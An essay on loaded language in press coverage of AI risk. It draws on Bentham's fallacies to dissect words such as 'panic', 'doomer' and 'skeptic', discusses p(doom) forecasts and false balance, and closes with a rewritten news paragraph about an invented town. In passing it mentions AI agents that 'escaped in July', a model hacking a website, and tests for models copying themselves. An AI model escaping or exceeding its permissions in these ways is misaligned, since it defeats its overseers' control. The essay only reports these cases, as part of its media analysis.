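Many of the words reporters usually use to describe someone's view of AI risk contain a judgment about the risk. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote about this problem in *The Book of Fallacies* (1824), a catalogue of bad arguments that politicians used against reform. Bentham thought that Aristotle, who had listed begging the question among the fallacies, had overlooked the most effective way to do it, with a single word.

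### Bentham's three kinds of name

Some names, such as "desire" and "habit", are neutral. Others, such as "industry" and "generosity", express approval, and still others, such as "lust" and "avarice", express disapproval. Someone who calls a man avaricious claims that he wants money and that he deserves blame for it. The second claim usually needs proof, but a listener who agrees with the first may accept the second without noticing.

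One of Bentham's examples is "innovation", which implied disapproval in his time. A politician who opposed an improvement could not call it a bad improvement without contradicting himself, so he called it an innovation. Every improvement is new, so nobody could easily prove the word wrong, and it gave his supporters an excuse to condemn the improvement.

"Panic" works in the same way. Many people were frightened in September 2026, so a reader of "the AI panic" can't easily object that nothing of the kind happened. But the word also implies that they were more frightened than they should have been.

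Bentham thought that this habit comes naturally and is very hard to unlearn. He drew up a table of human motives, with approving, disapproving and neutral names in parallel columns. A passage in Futility Closet's *Viewpoints* (2026) recommends imitating him and gives two examples from the table: "gluttony" opposite "love of the pleasures of the social board", and "public spirit" opposite "spite". Someone writing about AI could put "vigilance" opposite "panic" and "composure" opposite "complacency" to see how much of each word's meaning is praise or blame.

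The neutral column is harder to fill. Bentham admitted that many things have no neutral name, but added that one can express anything with enough words. "People who want a treaty because they think AI may cause extinction" is much longer than "doomers", but from it the reader learns what these people think and can decide whether they are right.

People who are good at noticing loaded words often notice only the ones their opponents use. Bentham, for example, didn't always follow his own advice. He suggested replacing "liberality", an approving word for governments' free spending of taxpayers' money, with "depredation", a disapproving one.

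### What the common words assume

Most words people use in the AI dispute combine a claim that an undecided person could confirm with one that depends on the size of the risk or on a person's motives.

| Word | What an undecided person could confirm | What the word adds |
|---|---|---|
| Panic | People are frightened or want action quickly | They are overreacting |
| Hype | Someone makes large claims about AI | The claims are exaggerated, perhaps to sell something |
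| Complacent | Someone isn't worried or isn't acting | They ought to be |
| Denial | Someone rejects or ignores a warning | The warning is true and they would rather not face it |
| Doomer | Someone thinks catastrophe is likely | They are gloomy or extreme |
| Skeptic | Someone doubts a claim | They are careful, or closed-minded, depending on the audience |
| Normal technology | AI has so far spread much as earlier inventions did | It will go on doing so |

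A sentence can make the same assumption without using any of these words. Oliver (2026), in *If AI could destroy us, why aren’t we screaming?*, writes that some situations are so threatening that "we simply act as if they aren't there", and that AI is the latest. He says he is no expert and feels he has no choice but to believe the serious people who say the danger is real. Some of the people he sees reading books in London may be in denial, but others may have heard the warning and found it weak.

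Questions can be loaded too. In *Why Doesn't the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, Wiggins (2026) sets out to explain why people underplay some risks and overstate others, and says he does not want to discuss whether the estimates of extinction risk are reasonable. But the question in his title needs an answer only if the risk ought to feel more frightening, which depends on those estimates. He begins by imagining a cheap new form of nuclear power with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone within 50 years. He is right that most people would refuse it, but he stipulates the 10 percent, which in the case of AI is one side's claim.

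"Doomer" is both an insult and a name that some people choose. Borretti (2026) applies it to himself in *The Education of a Doomer*, where he explains how he went from being excited about AI to being extremely concerned. The linguist Emily Bender opened an episode of her podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 (2024), by announcing "some doomers to deflate". In a 2026 episode of the same podcast, Nathalie Maréchal described Senator Bernie Sanders's "descent into doomerism". A reporter can call Borretti a doomer because he calls himself one, but that doesn't make it a fair name for Sanders.

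"Skeptic" sounds milder, though the people it describes often dislike it. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) calls a skeptic "the worst thing you can be in the AI world" and says that people in policy meetings apologize for sounding like skeptics before they raise a doubt. The website for *The AI Con*, Bender's book with the sociologist Alex Hanna, lists a Financial Times interview headlined "AI sceptic Emily Bender". The label describes Bender by the claims she rejects and leaves out what she believes, such as that AI companies are doing serious harm now.

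"The concerned" has a different fault, because it suggests that nobody else is concerned. But in the 2023 forecasting study, one skeptic considered even a 1 percent risk high. Labels like these are tolerable if a writer defines each one and never uses it as evidence about anybody's character.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue at length for the conclusion that AI is a "normal technology." A journalist who refers in passing to "a normal technology like AI" adopts that conclusion without arguing for it. Likewise, a journalist who writes about "the coming superintelligence" adopts their opponents' view. The word "normal" also sounds more reassuring than the thesis is, since normal technologies include cars, which kill more than a million people a year.

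Some critics object even to the term "artificial intelligence." Bender (2026) argues that it was a marketing term from the start. In her account, the computer scientist John McCarthy and his colleagues needed a name that would tie together their various projects, appeal to their funder, and distance them from the rival field of cybernetics. Salvaggio thinks the word "intelligence" leads people to treat a computer program as a mind. They may be right, but a newspaper that stopped using the term would confuse its readers.

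The Breakthrough Journal essay on AI risk objects to "misaligned" for a more practical reason. It says people use the word both for a model that obeys a request to make a bioweapon and for one that disobeys by hacking a website. A reporter can avoid the problem by describing what the model did.

### The objection to probabilities

A forecast such as "she puts the risk at 10 percent" neither praises nor blames anyone, so forecasts seem like an easy replacement for all these words. Several critics think, though, that asking for a probability already favors one side.

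Philip Ball, the writer in Prospect who found the "current panic" odd, argues that the real answer to people like Hubinger "is not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". He describes a BBC interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, called Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent "not unreasonable". The presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks that a century of stories about rebellious robots had prepared her to respond this way, and that the industry has used those stories to set the terms of debate.

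Ball also reports Bender's complaint that industry insiders get a credulous hearing whether they predict paradise or extinction, while journalists ignore the industry's critics or put them in a "sceptics box". A table of probabilities that lists Hubinger at 10 percent and Bender at nearly zero can have the same effect. It presents Bender as someone with a low estimate, although her main point is that people should be talking about something else.

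An answer that rejects the question is also hard to express as a number. Suppose a philosopher thinks "superintelligence" has no clear meaning. If an interviewer presses her for the probability that one will kill everybody, she may say 0.1 percent to be polite. The interviewer then reports that even a skeptic sees a one in a thousand chance of extinction, and the philosopher seems to have accepted an idea she thinks is confused.

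A number can also mean different things to different audiences. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10 percent "p(doom)", the usual shorthand for the probability of catastrophe, can mean inside a laboratory that researchers are enormously uncertain about something unprecedented. People outside the laboratory hear a risk that almost nobody would accept from a plane or a drug. Steven Poole calls p(doom) "pseudo-scientific" in *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* (2025).

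The philosopher Carissa Véliz, who has written a book about prophecy, told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses, not facts, and that people's wishes influence them. "The future doesn't get predicted – it gets produced," she wrote. She argues that published estimates of AI catastrophe vary so widely that we can learn little about the world from them. She also thinks forecasts can do harm, because frightened people may become paralyzed or hand power to companies that promise to keep them safe.

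An accurate forecast can also be about the wrong question. In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economist Tim Harford retells a story about planners at a large maker of mainframe computers. They carefully forecast how much computing power people would want, in millions of instructions per second, but did not seriously consider whether it would come from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. The forecast might have been perfect and still not have helped the company. Harford wonders whether swapping estimates of doom starts serious conversations about AI or is a way to avoid them.

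These are good objections to treating p(doom) as a neutral summary of the dispute, but using p(doom) doesn't always help the concerned. Yudkowsky and Soares make a conditional claim in the title of their book, that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence. Suppose someone thinks death is 90 percent likely if companies build it, but also thinks there is a 90 percent chance that governments will stop them from building it. Her overall estimate is 9 percent, which hides how dangerous she thinks the technology is. Asking for a number can also make the concerned look as if they are inventing one, since Hinton himself said that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate.

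### Judging without a number

People who want probabilities can reply that everyone judges the risk anyway. A government's decision to sign or reject a treaty depends partly on how likely the danger seems. Refusing to give a number doesn't avoid that judgment, and makes it harder for others to check.

The critics' own writing supports this reply. The Breakthrough Journal essay rejects p(doom) talk, but it compares probabilities when it calls extinction scenarios "far fetched" and asks for more attention to "plausible" catastrophes. The subtitle of Poole's article says that other catastrophes, from solar storms to asteroid strikes, are far more likely to destroy the planet. Véliz says that we learn little from predictions, but also that the superforecasters' low estimates are probably closer to the truth than the high ones.

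Someone who starts from zero to avoid judging the risk is still making a very confident estimate. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* doubts that anyone can accurately quantify the risk, but argues that estimates should start from zero because humanity has never gone extinct. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard formula for events that have never happened. After *n* occasions without the event, it puts the chance of the event on the next occasion at 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). People have existed for about 3,000 centuries, so the rule gives about 1 in 3,000 for the next century. Even that figure is of little use for estimating the risk from AI, because computers did not exist for nearly all of that time.

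The reply proves less than it may seem to, though, because a decision shows only a limit on someone's estimate of the risk. If a woman accepts the 2 percent action threshold for the precaution discussed earlier, but declines the precaution because she doesn't think it worth the cost, she has judged the risk to be below about 2 percent. Nobody can tell from this whether she would say 1 percent or one in a million, and she may not know herself.

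She might also honestly say that the risk is somewhere between 0.1 and 10 percent. The threshold lies inside that range, so she can't decide from the range alone. She needs a further principle, such as preparing for the worst case she finds credible or demanding good evidence before spending money. If she reported only the midpoint, about 5 percent, she would seem to have a clear reason to buy, and nobody would see that the decision depended on that principle.

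Some objections to AI development barely depend on the exact size of the risk. Véliz objects that the people who bear most of the risk are not the ones who decide to take it, and compares AI executives to bankers before the 2008 crash. The objection requires a risk large enough to matter, but it would be much the same at 1 percent as at 10 percent.

So the reply works against anyone who claims to make no judgment of likelihood. It doesn't show that the judgment must be a single number, or that extinction is the right event to ask about. Harford describes a project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, that also includes questions about smaller disasters, starting with the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. Ball could not easily object that a question about a thousand deaths comes from science fiction, and people can check the forecasts against the losses that occur.

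### Pairing the two faults

A writer can also seem fair by accusing both sides. A September 2026 Financial Times column by Soumaya Keynes, published in Arabic as *كيف تفكر في نهاية العالم؟* and in Spanish by El Cronista, begins by saying that some people are probably too calm about the end of humanity and others are perhaps too pessimistic.

Saying that Ann, at 0.4 percent, underestimates the risk and that Dan, at 5 percent, overestimates it is more even-handed than accusing one side, but it still claims that the true figure is between theirs. Both would be too calm if the risk were 20 percent, and too worried if it were 0.01 percent. The writer rejects both possibilities while seeming to stay out of the argument.

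Keynes mostly avoids this problem because the people she describes hold extreme views. The calm ones assume that machines will never turn on humanity or that someone could simply switch them off, and the pessimists insist that catastrophe is coming. She can safely say that the truth lies somewhere between impossible and certain. She doesn't say it lies near the middle, and she admits she can't tell readers which side is right.

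The rest of her column uses the pairing better, as advice for readers about their own thinking. She borrows a list of features that make a risk feel larger from the statistician David Spiegelhalter, such as being new, uncontrollable and poorly understood, and notes that AI has all of them. She then gives reasons people may feel too safe, such as that the agents that escaped in July did not hack the reader's inbox. A reader can consider both lists without deciding that the errors cancel out.

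She also warns that AI differs from Russian roulette, where a player knows there is one bullet in six chambers. With AI, nobody knows the odds or even the full range of outcomes. Without knowing the range, nobody can say where its middle is, which is another reason not to aim for it.

### Acting early or waiting for evidence

The International AI Safety Report, a review of the science by a large group of experts from many countries, describes the choice between acting early and waiting without accusing anyone, calling it an "evidence dilemma". Measures that governments take before there is good evidence of a danger may prove useless or unnecessary, but if governments wait for that evidence, the harm may come first.

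Both sides can recognize their own worry in this description, and it doesn't refer to anyone's state of mind. It is also compatible with facts that both sides accept. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 edition found that today's systems aren't capable of causing humanity to lose control. Hubinger, who is one of the concerned, does not dispute this.

But the word "dilemma" implies that the evidence is inconclusive, which some people on each side dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares think the case for danger is already strong enough to justify drastic action. A skeptic who thinks superintelligence is a confused idea sees no dilemma about whether to prepare for it. The word fits people who are unsure, and it may lead readers to see everyone else as overconfident.

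It also assumes that waiting will bring better evidence. It probably will for questions about what AI systems can do, since researchers constantly test new models. This is less clear for whether a system far more capable than people would turn on them, because people concerned about AI risk fear that the first good evidence would come too late.

"Early" and "wait" are slightly loaded as well. "Early" implies that something is coming, so a skeptic might prefer "premature". Bentham noticed that opponents of reform liked to pair the word "gradual" with "moderate", which made anyone who wanted to go faster seem immoderate. He also mocked officials who wanted to wait until mischief had happened. But he was writing about abuses that he thought everyone admitted, such as lawsuits that took six years when they needed only six weeks. With AI, people disagree about whether there is an abuse to correct,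 so mocking the delay would beg the question.

A writer can keep most of what is useful in the dilemma by naming the measure and the evidence, so that readers know what each person would do and when. For example, the writer might say, "She wants companies to test models for the ability to copy themselves before releasing them, and he would wait until a laboratory has seen a model copy itself."

### Refusing the two sides

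Some people object to dividing the debate in two at all. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) responds to a quarrel that followed an open letter that spring calling for a pause in AI development. According to the stereotype, one side cares about harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, and the other worries about AI escaping human control. The essay calls this a "false binary".

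The essay finds fault with each of the usual names for the two groups. "Near term" makes people who work on discrimination sound short-sighted, and discrimination will not end soon. "Long term" flatters the other group and may be inaccurate, since a loss of control could do serious harm within a decade. Using "safety" only for extinction implies that being wrongly refused a loan is not a matter of safety. The essay settles on "Ethics" and "Alignment" as good enough, capitalized to show that they are stereotypes.

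It also lists questions on which people disagree, including whether intelligence can be measured, whether AI will soon do most paid work, and whether companies profit from talk of extinction. Answers to these questions may go together, but many people combine them in ways that fit neither camp. Seven yes-or-no questions allow 128 combinations of answers, too many for two labels to distinguish. A reporter can often drop the labels and say which question two people disagree about.

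Although the essay set out to describe the people without dividing them, it names one main difference between the camps, which is how likely they think it is that AI will get out of control. It also assumes that conflict between the groups does more harm than good and that they should cooperate, though it acknowledges that some critics reject this. If one side is right and the other is helping companies avoid regulation, as some of these critics believe, then asking the two to cooperate isn't neutral.

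Refusing to sort people into two sides can also hide a real choice. People hold many views about AI, but a legislator voting on a ban on superintelligence can only vote yes, vote no, or abstain. An article about the vote has to report who supported the ban and who opposed it.

### Neutral about the answer, or about the question

A writer can be neutral about the answer to a question, such as how likely AI is to cause extinction, or about which question matters most, such as extinction or the power of AI companies. Separating these two kinds of neutrality clarifies much of the argument over framing.

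The title of Ball's other article on the subject, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026), takes a side both on extinction, with the word "fantasies", and on whether people should be asking about it, with the word "distraction". So does the title of a 2023 article by Bender and Hanna, "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype", which appears in Bender's list of publications at the University of Washington.

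The opposite complaint, that extinction gets too little attention, is also about which question matters. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the politician and economist Andrew Leigh said that economists study recessions, floods and wars, after which recovery is possible, but have largely neglected risks that could end humanity. He praised an earlier generation of economists for offering advice without waiting for perfect data.

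Researchers can be neutral about the answer to a question without being neutral about whether the question deserves study. The 2023 forecasting study recorded both groups' estimates in the same way, and each group could accept the results as a fair account of its view. Bender could accept them too and still object that the researchers had spent months on extinction instead of on discrimination or surveillance. Rewording the forecasts would not answer her objection, because it would be about the choice of subject.

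Staying neutral about the question is much harder, since nobody can write about everything. A journalist who spends a week on extinction can't spend that week on data centers. Even wording that everyone accepts may depend on leaving a subject out. Salvaggio says that policy meetings on AI use words such as "safety" and "responsibility" because everyone can support them, while people who bring up corporate power seem to be introducing politics. He draws a comparison with the Chevrolet Corvair, a car whose design got ahead of its safety. The scandal changed how companies built cars, but he says nobody at a conference on superhuman AI wants to discuss it.

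People who call extinction a distraction often assume that the risk is small. Jack Stilgoe, an expert on science policy whom Ball quotes, warns against building regulations around "a future fantasy". If there were a 10 percent chance of everyone dying within ten years, few people would call it a distraction from copyright disputes. So a reader can ask critics whether they would still use the word if the risk were that high. If they wouldn't, their objection depends on a low estimate of the risk, which they should defend. If they would, perhaps because they think a great deal can be done about surveillance but nothing useful about extinction, they have a separate point about priorities.

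Bentham describes a related trick, in which a politician who wants to stop a measure without attacking it points to another and asks, "Why not this?" He allowed one exception, for cases in which the first measure would get in the way of a better one. By that standard, a critic who calls extinction a distraction has to show that attention to it takes something away from other problems. Sometimes it may. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* reports that many people who work on present harms believe money and attention have gone to extinction instead, though people focused on extinction sometimes dispute this. But a rule requiring AI companies to report dangerous incidents could help with both present harms and the risk of extinction.

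It is also easier to stay neutral about the answer in one article than over a year of coverage. Suppose a newspaper prints a balanced story about extinction by AI every day and one story a year about pandemics. Its readers may come to think extinction by AI more likely just because it comes to mind so easily. The choice of question can also influence politics. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, a review of the unstated assumptions behind existential AI risk, note that a warning about extinction appeared in a speech to the European Parliament. About a year later, the European Commission appointed Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and prominent voice on extinction risk, to help lead work on its code of practice for AI.

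A writer can't solve this with better words, but she can tell readers which question she has chosen, mention the others that people consider more important, and avoid treating a preference for another question as proof of complacency.

### Rewriting a paragraph

Suppose a reporter in an invented town called Northfield hands in this paragraph:

> Panic over killer AI gripped Northfield on Tuesday after a whistleblower revealed that the technology could wipe out humanity by 2035. Doomers packed the town hall to demand a halt to the new data center. Complacent council members, in denial about the danger, dismissed it all as hype. The truth no doubt lies somewhere in the middle.

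Her editor asks to see her notes, and they rewrite the paragraph together.

The first phrase is "panic gripped Northfield". According to the notes, about 300 people came to the meeting and 40 spoke. Readers can decide for themselves from these facts whether it was an overreaction. If people had run from the building, the reporter could have written that.

Next they look at "a whistleblower revealed", which refers to Nora Lind, who used to test models for an AI company. A person can reveal only something true, and "whistleblower" suggests that she exposed wrongdoing, but Lind gave a forecast. So the reporter writes that Lind "told the meeting". The reporter also replaces "could wipe out humanity", which might mean a chance of one in a million or nine in ten. In her notes, Lind put the chance that AI kills most people by 2035 at 5 percent.

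The revision drops "doomers" because the word conveys an opinion of the speakers but not what they wanted. Eighteen of them had asked the council to delay the data center for a year, until the state has safety rules for AI. None had demanded a permanent halt, although the first draft seemed to imply that they had.

The third sentence takes longer to revise because it makes several accusations. According to the reporter's notes, Paul Marsh, who chairs the council, had read Lind's statement. He thought such a catastrophe was very unlikely and doubted that delaying one data center would prevent it. He also wanted the operator to report security incidents. The editor replaces "complacent", "in denial" and "dismissed it all as hype" with his reasons. If Marsh had said he hadn't read the statement and didn't intend to, the editor would have kept that, since it is a fact about how he reached his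 view. If a speaker had called him complacent, the reporter could have quoted her and given her reasons.

The editor then deletes the last sentence, which says the truth lies between Lind's view and Marsh's. Nobody at the meeting gave evidence for that, and the reporter added it only to sound fair.

Finally, the editor asks what the other 22 speakers said. Fourteen had complained about the data center's use of water and electricity, and eight had supported the project. The first draft left them all out, so it seemed as though the whole town had come to argue about extinction. The reporter adds them, along with the result of the vote:

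> About 300 people came to Northfield's town hall on Tuesday to discuss a planned data center. Of the 40 who spoke, 18 asked the council to delay it for a year, until the state has safety rules for AI. One of them, Nora Lind, who used to test models for an AI company, said she puts the chance of AI killing most people by 2035 at 5 percent. Paul Marsh, who chairs the council, said he had read her statement. He thinks such a catastrophe is very unlikely and doubts that delaying one data center would prevent it, but he wants the operator to report security incidents. Another 14 objected to the center's use of water and electricity, and eight supported the project. The council voted 5 to 2 to go ahead.

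The new version is about twice as long as the old one. Lind and Marsh could both accept it without changing their minds about AI. One of the 14 people who came to talk about water might still ask why Lind comes first.
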